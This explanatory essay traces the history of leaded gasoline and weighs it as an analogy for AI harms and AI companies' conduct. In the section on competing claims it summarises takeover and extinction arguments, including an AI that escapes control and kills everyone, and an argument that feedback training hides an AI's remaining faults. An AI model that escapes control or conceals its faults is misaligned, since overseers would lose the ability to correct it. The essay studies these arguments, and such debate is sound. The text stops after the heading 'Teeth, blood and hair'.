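# Leaded gasoline as an analogy for AI harms and AI companies' conduct

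## How leaded gasoline was sold, defended and withdrawn

Leaded gasoline is motor fuel containing a small amount of tetraethyl lead (TEL), a compound that stops an engine fault called knock. General Motors brought the fuel to market in the United States in February 1923, and by the mid-1930s most American gasoline contained lead. Car exhaust spread the lead through air, dust and soil, and it entered people's blood. Lead harms the brain, especially in children. The companies behind the additive paid for nearly all the early research on its safety. Leaded gasoline stayed on the American market for seven decades, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021.

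Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) companies now cite leaded gasoline as a precedent for what those companies are doing. Others object that laboratories can measure lead in blood, whereas the harms of AI are disputed, diffuse or yet to occur.

### Knock and its cures

An engine gets more power from its fuel if the piston compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before the spark. But if the compression is too high, part of the mixture explodes on its own instead of burning smoothly. This explosion, called knock, makes a hammering sound and soon ruins the engine, so it limited how efficient engines could be. Kovarik (1993) recounts in *The Ethyl Controversy*, using General Motors' papers, that most engines in 1916 ran at a compression ratio of only four or five to one.

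That year Charles Kettering, the inventor of the electric self-starter and later General Motors' head of research, gave the problem to a young mechanical engineer, Thomas Midgley. They came to see two kinds of solution. Refiners could blend in a large share of another fuel, such as 40 per cent benzene or 20 to 30 per cent ethanol, or chemists might find an additive that worked in trace amounts. Iodine worked but corroded engines and cost too much. Aniline also worked but smelled bad, and selenium smelled worse. On 9 December 1921 Midgley's team tried TEL, which eliminated the knock at a concentration of about one part in a thousand, so a penny's worth was enough to treat a gallon.

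They already knew that ethanol worked. Two months earlier Midgley had driven a high-compression car from Dayton, Ohio, to an engineers' meeting in Indianapolis on gasoline with 30 per cent alcohol, and told his audience that alcohol had "tremendous advantages and minor disadvantages". In May 1922, after TEL had been discovered, he still called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in a memo to Kettering. In March 1923, a month after leaded gasoline went on sale, he privately advised US Navy fliers planning a Pacific crossing not to use it because it still caused trouble with spark plugs and valves. He suggested a blend of gasoline, benzene and alcohol instead.

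Some of the objections to ethanol were valid. Prohibition made alcohol hard to obtain even for experiments, and the General Motors chemist T. A. Boyd calculated that replacing all the country's gasoline with ethanol would use up 46 per cent of all foodstuffs. But blending ethanol into gasoline was enough to stop knock, and Kovarik estimated that a 20 per cent blend would have taken about 9 per cent of the grain and sugar crops.

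The choice of TEL over ethanol came down to money. Midgley applied for a patent on an alcohol blend in 1920, so the usual explanation, that no one could patent ethanol, is too simple. But any distillery could make alcohol, while the owner of the TEL patents could collect on every treated gallon. In 1919 Frank Howard, a patent attorney who later spoke for Standard Oil of New Jersey and its partners, wrote that an oil producer with exclusive rights to an anti-knock fuel "could absolutely dominate the entire motor fuel market". *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that in 1923 Midgley estimated TEL could capture a fifth of the gasoline market at 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. General Motors and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation in August 1924 to sell TEL, with the chemical company DuPont, a part-owner of General Motors, as a manufacturer. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give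 way'* (Needleman and Gee) notes that the partners kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and its sales literature.

### Warnings, deaths and bans

Warnings about TEL came before its first sale. In October 1922 a laboratory director at the US Public Health Service wrote that it might be a "serious menace to public health", because lead dust would probably linger near the ground on busy streets. The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, then asked the chairman of General Motors, Pierre du Pont, whether the company had considered that lead poisoning builds up from tiny daily doses. Midgley, who had lead poisoning himself that winter, replied that the company had given the question "very serious consideration", "although no actual experimental data has been ...". He was nevertheless confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

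The first people to die were the workers who made the additive. They had to open reactor vessels between stages, and they breathed concentrated vapour. In late October 1924, workers at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent, and several ended up in straitjackets. Kovarik counts seven dead and 33 in hospital at Bayway, ten dead at a DuPont plant and at least two dead in Dayton. Needleman and Gee give lower figures of five deaths at Bayway and at least six elsewhere.

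A Bayway supervisor suggested that the men had gone insane from working too hard. At a press conference on 30 October, Midgley poured the fluid over his hands, held a bottle of it under his nose for a minute, and blamed the injuries on workers who ignored instructions. The next day the federal Bureau of Mines published a study of animals exposed to exhaust, in which it described the danger of lead building up in the streets as "seemingly remote". General Motors had paid for the study, and the Bureau had agreed to submit drafts to Ethyl for approval. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, objected that the Bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate in them.

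New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. On 5 May 1925, two weeks before a federal conference on the subject, the makers of TEL suspended distribution themselves. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes the suspension as a masterly piece of public relations.

### The conference of May 1925

More than a hundred people from industry, labour and public health met in Washington on 20 May. Cumming opened by reminding them that no federal law let his service stop the sale of TEL across state lines, even if TEL proved harmful.

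Kettering argued that TEL was necessary. He conceded that alcohol and other fuels could prevent knock, but not in the great volume of ordinary gasoline that the country burned. Howard called TEL an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the nation should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Kettering and Howard knew more about the alternatives than they disclosed. Four months later, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends were as good as Standard's leaded gasoline or better, and so well established around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not displace them. The organisers had planned to hear from inventors of rival additives, but they dropped the subject at the last minute and closed the conference after one day.

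Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had earlier turned down an offer to study TEL for General Motors because it would not have given him enough freedom. He predicted that lead poisoning would come on "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed. Hamilton pointed out that an inspector can control conditions in a factory, "but how can you control the whole country?" She urged the industry to find another way to prevent engine knock. In the corridor she called Kettering a murderer. When she said there were thousands of better things to put in gasoline, he offered her twice her salary to name one.

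The most consequential speech came from Robert Kehoe, a 31-year-old physician at the University of Cincinnati whom Kettering had hired the year before to investigate the hazards in the TEL plants. Kehoe treated the risk to workers and the risk to the public separately. He said that care and discipline could eliminate the danger in the plants. On the risk to the public, he said the company was interested in facts, not opinions. He promised that "if it can be shown" that "an actual hazard exists", the distribution of leaded gasoline "will be discontinued from that moment". Until then, he argued, no one should discard so useful a material because of opinion.

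Historians call this rule the Kehoe paradigm. It puts the burden of proof on a product's critics, so the product stays on sale until they prove it harmful. At the same meeting, a New York hospital doctor named Touart proposed the opposite. He said leaded gasoline was "under suspicion" and should stay off the market until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is complete, but in 1925 much of it was missing.

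### What the experts knew in 1925, and what they did not

No one could seriously dispute that concentrated TEL was acutely poisonous or that lead builds up in the body. The deaths had just shown how poisonous TEL was, and DuPont later admitted in a confidential history that the partners had known. Cumming had said in his 1922 letter that lead accumulates, and David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, told the conference that doctors had a century of observations on what lead dust does to people who work in it.

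Nobody knew what low doses would do to the public. No independent scientist had measured how much lead from exhaust collected in city streets, or how much of it reached the blood of people walking there. No driver or pedestrian had a confirmed case of poisoning. Nriagu, a severe critic of the industry, grants that the health experts had little evidence for their claims about the general public. They reasoned well from what was known about workers in the lead trades, but they could not quantify the danger to people on the street. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, concluded that the fuel was safe because it had been sold for 27 months without a reported poisoning. His inference was poor, since a slow, cumulative illness with vague symptoms was unlikely to be recognized in that time.

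In 1925 there was no proof that leaded exhaust damaged children, so the Ethyl partners were not hiding any. But a chronic danger was plausible and unmeasured, and they went ahead after doing almost nothing to measure it. They also misled the conference about the alternatives.

### From provisional approval to forty years of delay

The conference asked the Surgeon General to appoint an expert committee, to pay for its inquiry only with public money, and to have an answer by January if possible. The committee had about seven months. It examined 252 chauffeurs, garage hands, filling-station attendants and factory workers, and found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious outward signs of lead poisoning. To estimate everyone else's exposure, it relied on a test by Ethyl's laboratory in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay inside the engine. Kovarik considers this a plain error,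 because lead could have built up in the engine only at first, and independent researchers in the 1960s found far more of it in city air than the committee had allowed for.

In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for prohibiting leaded gasoline, provided that proper regulations governed its sale and use. Its members knew their evidence was thin, and warned that wider and longer use might cause chronic disease in susceptible people. They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". Sales resumed that June.

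The investigation lapsed almost at once. The committee had urged the Public Health Service to ask Congress for money for long-term studies, but the service never carried them out. It followed Kehoe's advice that, since there was no evidence of immediate danger, research should continue "at the expense of the industry most concerned". The service also recommended a ceiling of 3 cubic centimetres of TEL per gallon. Ethyl quickly agreed, which removed any pressure for the binding rules that the committee had made a condition of its approval.

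Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors then put up an initial $130,000 for a laboratory in Cincinnati, named after Kettering, with Kehoe as its director. He was also a professor at the university and Ethyl's medical director. The university paid him a dollar a year, and the lead industry paid the rest of his salary and most of his research costs. He used the laboratory's work to argue that lead below a certain threshold does no harm. For about four decades almost nobody else studied the question. In 1966 Kehoe told a Senate committee, with some pride, that his laboratory had done most of the research on lead in the general population and that the makers of lead additives had financed it.

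The public forgot the committee's 1926 caveats. The press had widely reported its finding as showing that leaded gasoline was safe, and in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising Ethyl gasoline, which it declared "entirely safe" for motorists and the public.

The paradigm and the funding reinforced each other, because only proof of harm could stop sales, proof required research, and the sellers paid for the research. Nriagu, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, observes that the rule suited Ethyl whether or not leaded gasoline was harmful. Ethyl would have been right to sell it if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, the proof would take decades, because an opponent can find some uncertainty in any study. The public would carry the risk in the meantime. By 1975 American cars were burning more than 200,000 tons of lead a year. J. F. Cole, defending lead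 additives in print that year, still called ignorance of their effects "a reason for continued research but not a reason for stringent restrictions".

A public agency helped industry do this. It had the committee's warning but chose to leave the work to the companies with the most to lose from it.

### How the fuel came off the market

Independent scientists from outside the field broke the monopoly. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that modern exposure to lead was far above natural levels, and in the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman linked lead in children's teeth to worse school performance. But the first strong push against lead came partly from carmakers. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 per cent cut in three other pollutants from cars, and carmakers planned to meet it with the catalytic converter, an exhaust device with platinum surfaces that are ruined by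 lead. General Motors, which had sold its interest in Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded fuel.

The same act let the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In January 1973 the agency required an unleaded grade to be generally available by July 1974, to protect the converters. That November, on health grounds, it ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of all gasoline in stages, from about 2.2 grams per gallon to roughly 0.5 by the end of the decade. The EPA (1973) expected this to cost the oil industry up to $75 million, less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

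Ethyl, DuPont and others sued, and in December 1974 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the health rules, with one dissent. The full court restored them in March 1976 by five votes to four. The dispute in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1976) was over how much proof the agency needed. The companies said the law required proof that gasoline lead by itself caused actual harm. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, admitted that hard proof was scarce. People also take in lead from food and old paint, and its source makes no difference once it is in the blood, so the effect of any one source is almost impossible to isolate. But he reasoned that to endanger means to threaten, and a threat comes before an injury, so the agency could act on "a significant risk of harm". It could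 also consider gasoline lead as an addition to the lead people took in from other sources. For fuel additives, the ruling overturned the Kehoe paradigm in law.

By the 1980s the EPA could also estimate the harm in dollars. In 1985 it cut the limit from 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.10, effective in January 1986. The agency's own analysis, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), put the benefits for 1986 at $7.8 billion and the refining costs at $608 million, in 1983 dollars. Three quarters of those benefits came from lower blood pressure in middle-aged men, but that finding was so new that the agency declined to rely on it. The remaining benefits were about $1.9 billion, still three times the cost. They included $600 million saved on medical care and remedial teaching for children. The largest item was $914 million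 saved on car maintenance, because lead corrodes exhaust systems and fouls spark plugs.

The same analysts predicted that in 1986 the rule would keep 172,000 children's blood lead from exceeding 25 micrograms per decilitre, the level at which federal health officials then advised follow-up. Children's blood lead was already falling. The average for children under six was 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s and, by Kovarik's account, 3.6 in 1996.

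A full American ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. Leaded fuel had made up only 0.6 per cent of the country's gasoline sales the year before, the EPA (1996) reported, and the ban did not cover aircraft, racing cars, farm machinery or boats. Japan had been the first country to prohibit leaded gasoline completely, in 1986, according to Our World in Data. Poorer countries took much longer. The United Nations Environment Programme's announcement *Era of leaded petrol over* (UNEP 2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded gasoline in 2002 and cites an estimate that ending its use prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. Filling stations in Algeria, the last to sell leaded gasoline, stopped in July 2021, 98 years after the first American sales.

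## The arguments for and against the comparison

Pollution is a familiar metaphor for AI. *AI is Like…*, a literature review of comparisons used in AI policy, lists both "environmental pollutant" and "societal pollutant (toxin)". Writers who use the more specific comparison to leaded gasoline disagree about what lesson to draw from it. The debate involves four claims, and a reader can accept one without accepting the rest.

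### Four claims from one history

The bluntest comparison comes from Lauren Weinstein, who runs a mailing list on internet privacy. In *AI and Gasoline*, Weinstein (2026) wrote that the makers of leaded gasoline knew it was dangerous and knew of alternatives, but chose lead for profit. He sees "the same kind of corporate mindset" in how large technology companies sell generative AI. He writes about harms that are already here and does not mention extinction. He argues that data centres pollute the air and strain power and water supplies to produce low-quality output ("slop") that nobody needs, and that the companies want to addict people to it so that they will eventually have to pay.

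Greg Wilson, a programmer and teacher, is more interested in why nobody is held responsible for harm of this kind. In *Cognitive Pollution Revisited* (2026), he observes that engineers learn to think about traceable failures, such as a faulty valve that makes a boiler explode. Leaded gasoline lowered the intelligence of a generation of children, but no single tank measurably injured anyone. The law requires a direct and proximate cause, roughly a short, traceable link between one party's act and one victim's injury, which diffuse harm lacks. Wilson wants legislation that makes technology companies liable for the damage their products do to users' mental health. His examples come from social media, though. He names AI once, at the end of a list of industries that manufactured doubt, and gives no instance of an AI company doing so.

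John Wentworth, who studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want, used leaded gasoline in an argument about existential risk. Engineers normally make things safe by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) argues that humanity probably survives if this process works for AI, so the cases to worry about are those where it fails. It can fail because nobody knows what to look for. Suppose an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. The generator works, and the plans spread around the world before people discover that it converts easily into a bomb, because the person who requested it never thought to ask. Leaded gasoline is Wentworth's milder, real example. Its problems were "nonobvious", and it took decades of widespread use to expose them because no laboratory test could have done so. "A test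 would have had to run for decades, at large scale," he writes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are interested in Midgley himself. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that an AI much smarter than people would kill everyone, and chapter 12 uses the story of leaded gasoline to explain why clever people might build one anyway. The review in India's World highlights that Midgley took a vacation to recover from lead poisoning and then came back to promote lead as safe. The chapter's online supplement, *Making Sense of the Death Race*, compares him to Isaac Newton and the statistician Ronald Fisher. Newton poisoned himself with mercury during decades of alchemy. Fisher smoked, and defenders of cigarettes used his work to argue before Congress that correlation did not prove they caused lung cancer. According to the supplement, all three men deluded themselves into thinking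 that something dangerous was safe.

Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter about transport, limits the lead comparison to useful tools that do unintended harm because their makers were careless or callous (*Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.*, 2024, republished 2026). He cites Amazon's attempt to automate résumé screening, which produced a program that marked down women, and imagines companion chatbots that draw lonely people further into isolation. He compares autonomous drones to dynamite, which is equally good for building and for killing. He compares an AI that designs bioweapons, or one that escapes control and kills everyone, to mustard gas.

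Miller proposes a different remedy for each chemical. For lead, it is listening to critics before the product spreads. For dynamite, it is ensuring that defenders have the tools too. For mustard gas, it is an international agreement, which the world reached in 1925, only eight years after the gas first appeared on the Western Front. Miller credits Wentworth with making the lead comparison first. But in Miller's scheme extinction belongs with mustard gas, so Wentworth, Yudkowsky and Soares have picked the wrong chemical.

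### Was the danger known or hidden?

Weinstein charges that the companies knowingly put profit ahead of safety, which can be true only if they knew of the danger. But if they knew, or could easily have found out, then lead is a poor example for Wentworth of a problem that honest testing fails to catch. The record of 1925 partly supports both arguments.

Weinstein's claims about the factories and the alternatives are well supported. Before leaded gasoline went on sale, Midgley and Kettering received private warnings from scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale, and from Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead (TEL) for years. According to Kovarik, Kraus called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and said that one of the professors overseeing his dissertation had died of it. Midgley told the American Chemical Society in April 1925 that TEL was the only material available, although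 his own 1922 paper had described alcohol and benzene as established ways to reduce knock. The companies were wrong to ignore the experts' warnings, but those warnings were not proof of harm to the general public, because nobody had yet measured that danger.

Wentworth is right that no test in 1925 could have shown exhaust lowering children's intelligence, because that required a large exposed population and many years. His fusion generator is a worse fit, because it is dangerous when nobody asks about the risk, and the Public Health Service asked about lead in the streets four months before the first sale. Some useful tests would have taken months, such as measuring lead in the air and dust of busy streets and in the blood of people who lived beside them. In a study from 1961, the Public Health Service sampled the air of Los Angeles, Cincinnati and Philadelphia and found high lead levels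 there and in many people's blood. Some of the delay in finding the harm came from how slowly lead poisons people, but much of it came from leaving the research to Ethyl's laboratory for forty years.

Wentworth's and Weinstein's claims hold up only in part. Wentworth is right that evidence of slow harm arrives after the product is already in wide use, and Weinstein is right that the companies had reason to look for such evidence and did not.

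### Midgley and the executives who admit the danger

It is hard to tell whether Midgley deceived himself. He breathed TEL fumes in front of reporters after it had already made him ill, which he would have been unlikely to do if he privately believed the warnings. The New York Times' *The Brilliant Inventor Who Made Two of History's Biggest Mistakes*, by Steven Johnson, grants him "the best of intentions". Frank Howard recalled that Midgley used to point out that everyone already took in lead, even from Dayton's tap water. Howard said such facts seemed to the partners to "provide an answer to the hysteria". It sounds as if they had persuaded themselves. Midgley's denial that there were alternatives is harder to explain as self-deception, because he had tested them.

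Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the executives of AI companies are harder to fit into this story. Midgley, Fisher and Newton believed that something dangerous was safe, but many of the people who run frontier AI developers say openly that their product may be catastrophic. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10 to 25 per cent. By comparison, according to the supplement, bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years.

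AI companies' public warnings about their own products are unusual in industrial history. In *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, Wittasek (2026), a fire-protection engineer, looked at cars, aircraft, electric light, boilers and elevators and found no company that began by warning the public about its own product. In May 2023, the heads of three of the largest AI companies signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics, including AlgorithmWatch in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, think such warnings serve the companies' interests.

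So Yudkowsky and Soares need something besides denial to explain the behaviour. They suggest that researchers have grown used to enormous risks and fall in love with their own solutions, and that some repeat arguments about extinction without feeling that the words describe anything real. They admit that much of this is guesswork about other people's minds. Anaesthetists, mentioned in a footnote in the supplement, may be a better precedent than Midgley. For more than two decades they accepted a death rate over a hundred times higher than today's. They had studied the deaths extensively, but the rate looked good compared with the rest of medicine, and it fell only when they adopted simple monitoring standards in the 1980s.

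### Harms that people still dispute

A laboratory can report the lead in a child's blood as a single number, but AI's harms have no similar measure, which is a problem for any version of the comparison. The writers above name dirty air, slop, addiction, biased hiring and human extinction. These have no common unit, and the evidence for them ranges from good to none. Critics who call AI the new lead assume that it does similar harm, which they have to prove.

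The usual reply is that lead's harm to the public was also disputed and diffuse for decades. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, gives the example of lead in food. Nobody can notice it in one meal, but small amounts can add up to widespread mental harm, which people now avoid only because regulators watch for it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have used the demand for evidence to delay regulation. They still want governments to act on evidence, so they propose that the first regulations make AI risks easier to identify and study, and list 15 goals for doing so. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, quotes a former head of research at British American Tobacco who came to think that a demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

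These are good arguments against the Kehoe paradigm, but they do not show that any particular AI harm is real. People cannot tell a diffuse harm from an imaginary one without measuring it, and lead's critics eventually won because they measured the harm from lead.

Some of the harms on Weinstein's list are measurable now. Newsday's *AI is already damaging human life. We gave it a head start* (2026), a column by Mark Gongloff of Bloomberg, cites a Financial Times estimate that the 60 biggest American data centres under construction could emit 101.5 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, as much as 24 million cars. Iowa's utilities burned more coal as data centres multiplied, and emissions of fine particles rose by over 50 per cent at each of the two largest utilities. Soot is already known to harm the lungs. But it comes from the power station, and cleaner electricity would remove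 it without changing the AI, whereas leaded gasoline was itself poisonous.

### One additive against a technology with many uses

TEL did one job, preventing engine knock, and refiners could do it in other ways, such as adding ethanol, at little extra cost. A single AI model can translate a letter, write software and tutor a child, and no available substitute does all three. On this view, the comparison supports withdrawing AI but obscures how much more a country would lose by doing so than it lost by withdrawing lead.

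The defenders of TEL also said that its benefits were too large to give up. In November 1924 the New York Times saw no reason to abandon a substance that promised a large economic gain, and remarked that nobody wanted to stop building aeroplanes because flying was risky. The editor of the American Chemical Society's journal said it would be "folly" to discontinue something that saved petroleum. The substitutes were much less obvious to the public then than they are now, because the leading experts on engines denied that they existed. This history is a reason to distrust sellers who call their product indispensable, but they may well be right about many uses of AI.

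A better answer, based on Miller's sorting, is to compare lead with particular uses of AI rather than AI as a whole. Amazon could hire people without its screening program, and a country could restrict companion chatbots for children while keeping its translation software. This makes the comparison narrower but much easier to defend.

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* instead compares AI with PFAS, synthetic compounds that manufacturers put into products ranging from raincoats to food packaging and that are now in water supplies and human blood. PFAS had many uses, so this comparison avoids the objection about a single additive. The case for concealment is also clearer than with leaded gasoline, because the Ethyl partners had collected little evidence that they could suppress in 1925. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont, which also made TEL, realised that low doses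 of PFAS seemed to enlarge the livers of rats, and the company suppressed the evidence.

The essay is most useful on what regulators do when the data run out. At very low doses, they usually have to assume a dose-response relation. They can assume that harm falls in proportion to the dose all the way to zero, or that there is no harm below some threshold. The resulting risk estimates can differ by orders of magnitude, so the choice of assumption partly determines the policy. Kehoe's career supports this point. His experiments on human subjects put the threshold for visible symptoms at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, and doctors used those figures to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980. The essay predicts a similar struggle over the tests used to decide whether an AI model is fit for release, and recommends that governments assess the size of a risk separately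 from deciding whether to accept it.

It also acknowledges where the comparison fails. The list of chemicals to regulate is essentially finite, while developers keep changing their models, and a minor change can noticeably raise or lower a model's safety. Restricting a machine that produces text also raises questions of free expression that restricting a product like a raincoat does not.

### Mistakes that nobody could correct

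For existential risk, the comparison with leaded gasoline is either irrelevant or falsely comforting, because society found its mistake with lead and corrected it. Governments removed the fuel despite determined opposition from the industry, and the lead in children's blood fell, though the people already harmed did not get back what they had lost. That looks like trial and error working slowly, and no such correction would be possible after an extinction.

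Wentworth anticipated part of this. He grants that anything that could wipe out humanity would be more obvious than lead, since "Dead bodies draw attention". But lead made people less intelligent and more aggressive, and he can imagine something doing this on a larger scale, over years or decades, until people can no longer prevent a disaster they would once have avoided. He does not claim this is likely. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference and use it in their argument. They say the recklessness is ordinary, but this time there will be "no one left behind" to learn from it.

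In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject the premise that there is a sharp line between an AI too weak to resist control and one strong enough to kill everybody. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world. They say AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, in which people can observe problems and fix them, and that observing and fixing problems is how OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. A reader of Wentworth's post made a milder version of the same objection, that iterative design can partly work. Wentworth answered that he thinks it fails with a probability close to 1 for aligning AI as capable as people. The reader did not think his arguments justified that much confidence.

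Lead also had a middle range, and what happened there should worry both sides. The deaths of 1924 were a visible warning, and the companies responded by treating them as a matter of factory discipline while lead kept collecting in the streets. Wentworth fears the same of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI on people's judgements of its answers. He argues that it fixes the faults people notice and makes the remaining ones harder to see.

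### The alarms that came to nothing

Yudkowsky and Soares write that people have minimised and ignored many catastrophic risks throughout history, including leaded petrol. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) responds that many predicted catastrophes never happened, from Malthus's warnings about population to the Y2K computer bug. Yudkowsky himself once said that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010".

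In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that since the First World War the public has believed in one technological doomsday after another: bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation, resource exhaustion and nuclear winter. People wait twenty or thirty years for each one and then lose interest, and nobody announces that the prediction failed. If he is right, the comparison with lead relies on a biased sample of past warnings, because people remember the warning about lead, which came true, and forget the false alarms.

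Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction still needs judging on its merits, and the Guardian's reviewer adds that a serial doom-monger can be right. Landau-Taylor also counts poisonous industrial pollution among the failed apocalypses, but says the prediction failed because wealthy countries made industry clean up in the 1970s, which is when the United States began to take lead out of gasoline. A warning that people heeded can later look much like a false one. Without a count of how often warnings like Hamilton's turn out to be right, lead shows only that they can be. That is a problem for anyone who uses lead to make extinction seem more likely, but it hardly affects Wilson, who needs one clear example of how the law handles diffuse harm, which lead provides.

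### Parables and evidence

Barnett and colleagues object mainly to Yudkowsky and Soares's method. In the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between imaginary aliens, over 1,400 on an imaginary company, and almost no experiments. They say nobody can test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* likewise finds "a daisy chain of thought experiments" where there should be extraordinary evidence.

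The story of Midgley and leaded gasoline really happened, which makes it better evidence than a parable. But it is evidence about how engineers and companies behave, and it has no bearing on whether a machine will develop goals that conflict with human life.

An analogy can still be useful without being proof. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews academic work comparing AI with nuclear technology, found that researchers use the comparison for several purposes that do not depend on close similarity, and that the differences can even make it more informative. The history of leaded gasoline can similarly suggest questions about who funds AI safety research, who bears the burden of proof, and whether anyone has measured exposure to AI, but answering them requires evidence about AI itself.

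Readers discussing the essay by Barnett and colleagues questioned the financial interests on both sides. One found it hard to trust the founders of Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. Another replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and would struggle to raise that money if he announced that the danger was small. Neither point shows who is right about AI. Hamilton had raised a similar worry about leaded gasoline, telling the Surgeon General that workers would always doubt any finding of safety from the Bureau of Mines study because General Motors had paid for it.

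## Whether AI harms can be demonstrated as lead's were

For decades, critics of leaded gasoline lacked proof that it harmed the public, and no single study provided that proof. Scientists had to show that the lead in people's bodies was not natural, that much of it came from gasoline, and that it damaged children even in amounts too small to make them visibly ill.

### Kehoe's case for a safe level

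Robert Kehoe did more than demand proof from his critics. He also had measurements.

Kehoe first compared men who handled TEL at the Dayton plant with men who had other jobs there. Both groups excreted lead, so he concluded that lead was naturally present in everyone and could not be very harmful. His critics objected that everyone at the plant breathed the fumes. According to Needleman and Gee, Kehoe came to accept their point and looked for unexposed people in a farming village outside Mexico City. He found lead in the villagers' food, utensils and excreta, and took this as proof that lead is a normal part of the body. The village was also a poor choice, because lead from pottery glazes gets into food.

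He also measured how much lead volunteers took in and how much they excreted. In most cases the two came into balance, which suggested that lead would not build up in the body indefinitely. He put the safe concentration in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, based on experiments in sealed chambers. The balance was a real finding, but it showed only that the level of lead in the body stops rising, and that level could still be harmful.

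Kehoe's strongest evidence was for a threshold for lead poisoning. *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (Kehoe, 1960) reports blood tests from five groups of factory workers, with group averages from 42 to 130 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood (roughly a decilitre). Doctors had seen poisoning only in people above about 80 micrograms. In this paper Kehoe applied that limit to children too, rather than the lower limit of 60 that the PFAS essay reports.

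The threshold depended on what Kehoe counted as poisoning, and he counted only workers whom a doctor could diagnose. He admitted that further research "may identify toxic effects which are not now recognizable". He also warned against using the illness to set the threshold and then using the threshold to define the illness, though he added that good research often has to do something similar. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of childhood lead poisoning, reports that until the mid-to-late 1960s doctors thought of it as an acute brain disease, and the children they diagnosed generally had more than 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. They did not count a child with half that much lead and trouble reading as poisoned.

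### Patterson's missing baseline

Clair Patterson encountered lead contamination while working out the age of the Earth from traces of lead in minerals, which required keeping modern lead out of his samples. In 1965 he argued that Kehoe had confused typical lead levels with natural ones. If everyone is contaminated, comparing people with one another cannot reveal it.

Patterson could not measure an uncontaminated person either, because there were none. According to *Lead*, Caltech's October 1965 summary of his work, he inferred the natural level from the amounts of chemically related metals, such as barium and mercury, in people and their surroundings. He estimated that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He and his colleagues also compared the proportions of lead's isotopes, its heavier and lighter atoms, which vary between ores. The proportions were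 the same in lead from Los Angeles air, San Diego gasoline and snow on a remote slope of Mount Lassen, but different in lead that had settled on the ocean floor off California in prehistoric times.

Kehoe and Patterson could draw opposite conclusions from the same measurements. City air in the 1960s held a little over 1 microgram of lead per cubic metre. That was about a hundredth of Kehoe's safe limit, but Nriagu reports that Patterson put the natural level at 0.0005 micrograms, so by his estimate city air held about 2,000 times as much lead as it had before industry. Average blood lead was about 25 micrograms per 100 grams, which was below Kehoe's limit of 80 but far above what Patterson thought human bodies had evolved to handle.

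Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that it could be "faced and demolished". The paper's argument survived. Patterson later measured the lead in dated layers of Greenland's ice, which gave him a record of past pollution to compare with what he had inferred.

None of this proved that ordinary exposure hurt anyone, since an unnatural amount of lead might still be harmless. Patterson told a Senate committee in 1966 that the body responds to lead along a continuum, with classical poisoning at one extreme, but he had no measurements of the milder effects.

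### Teeth, blood and hair

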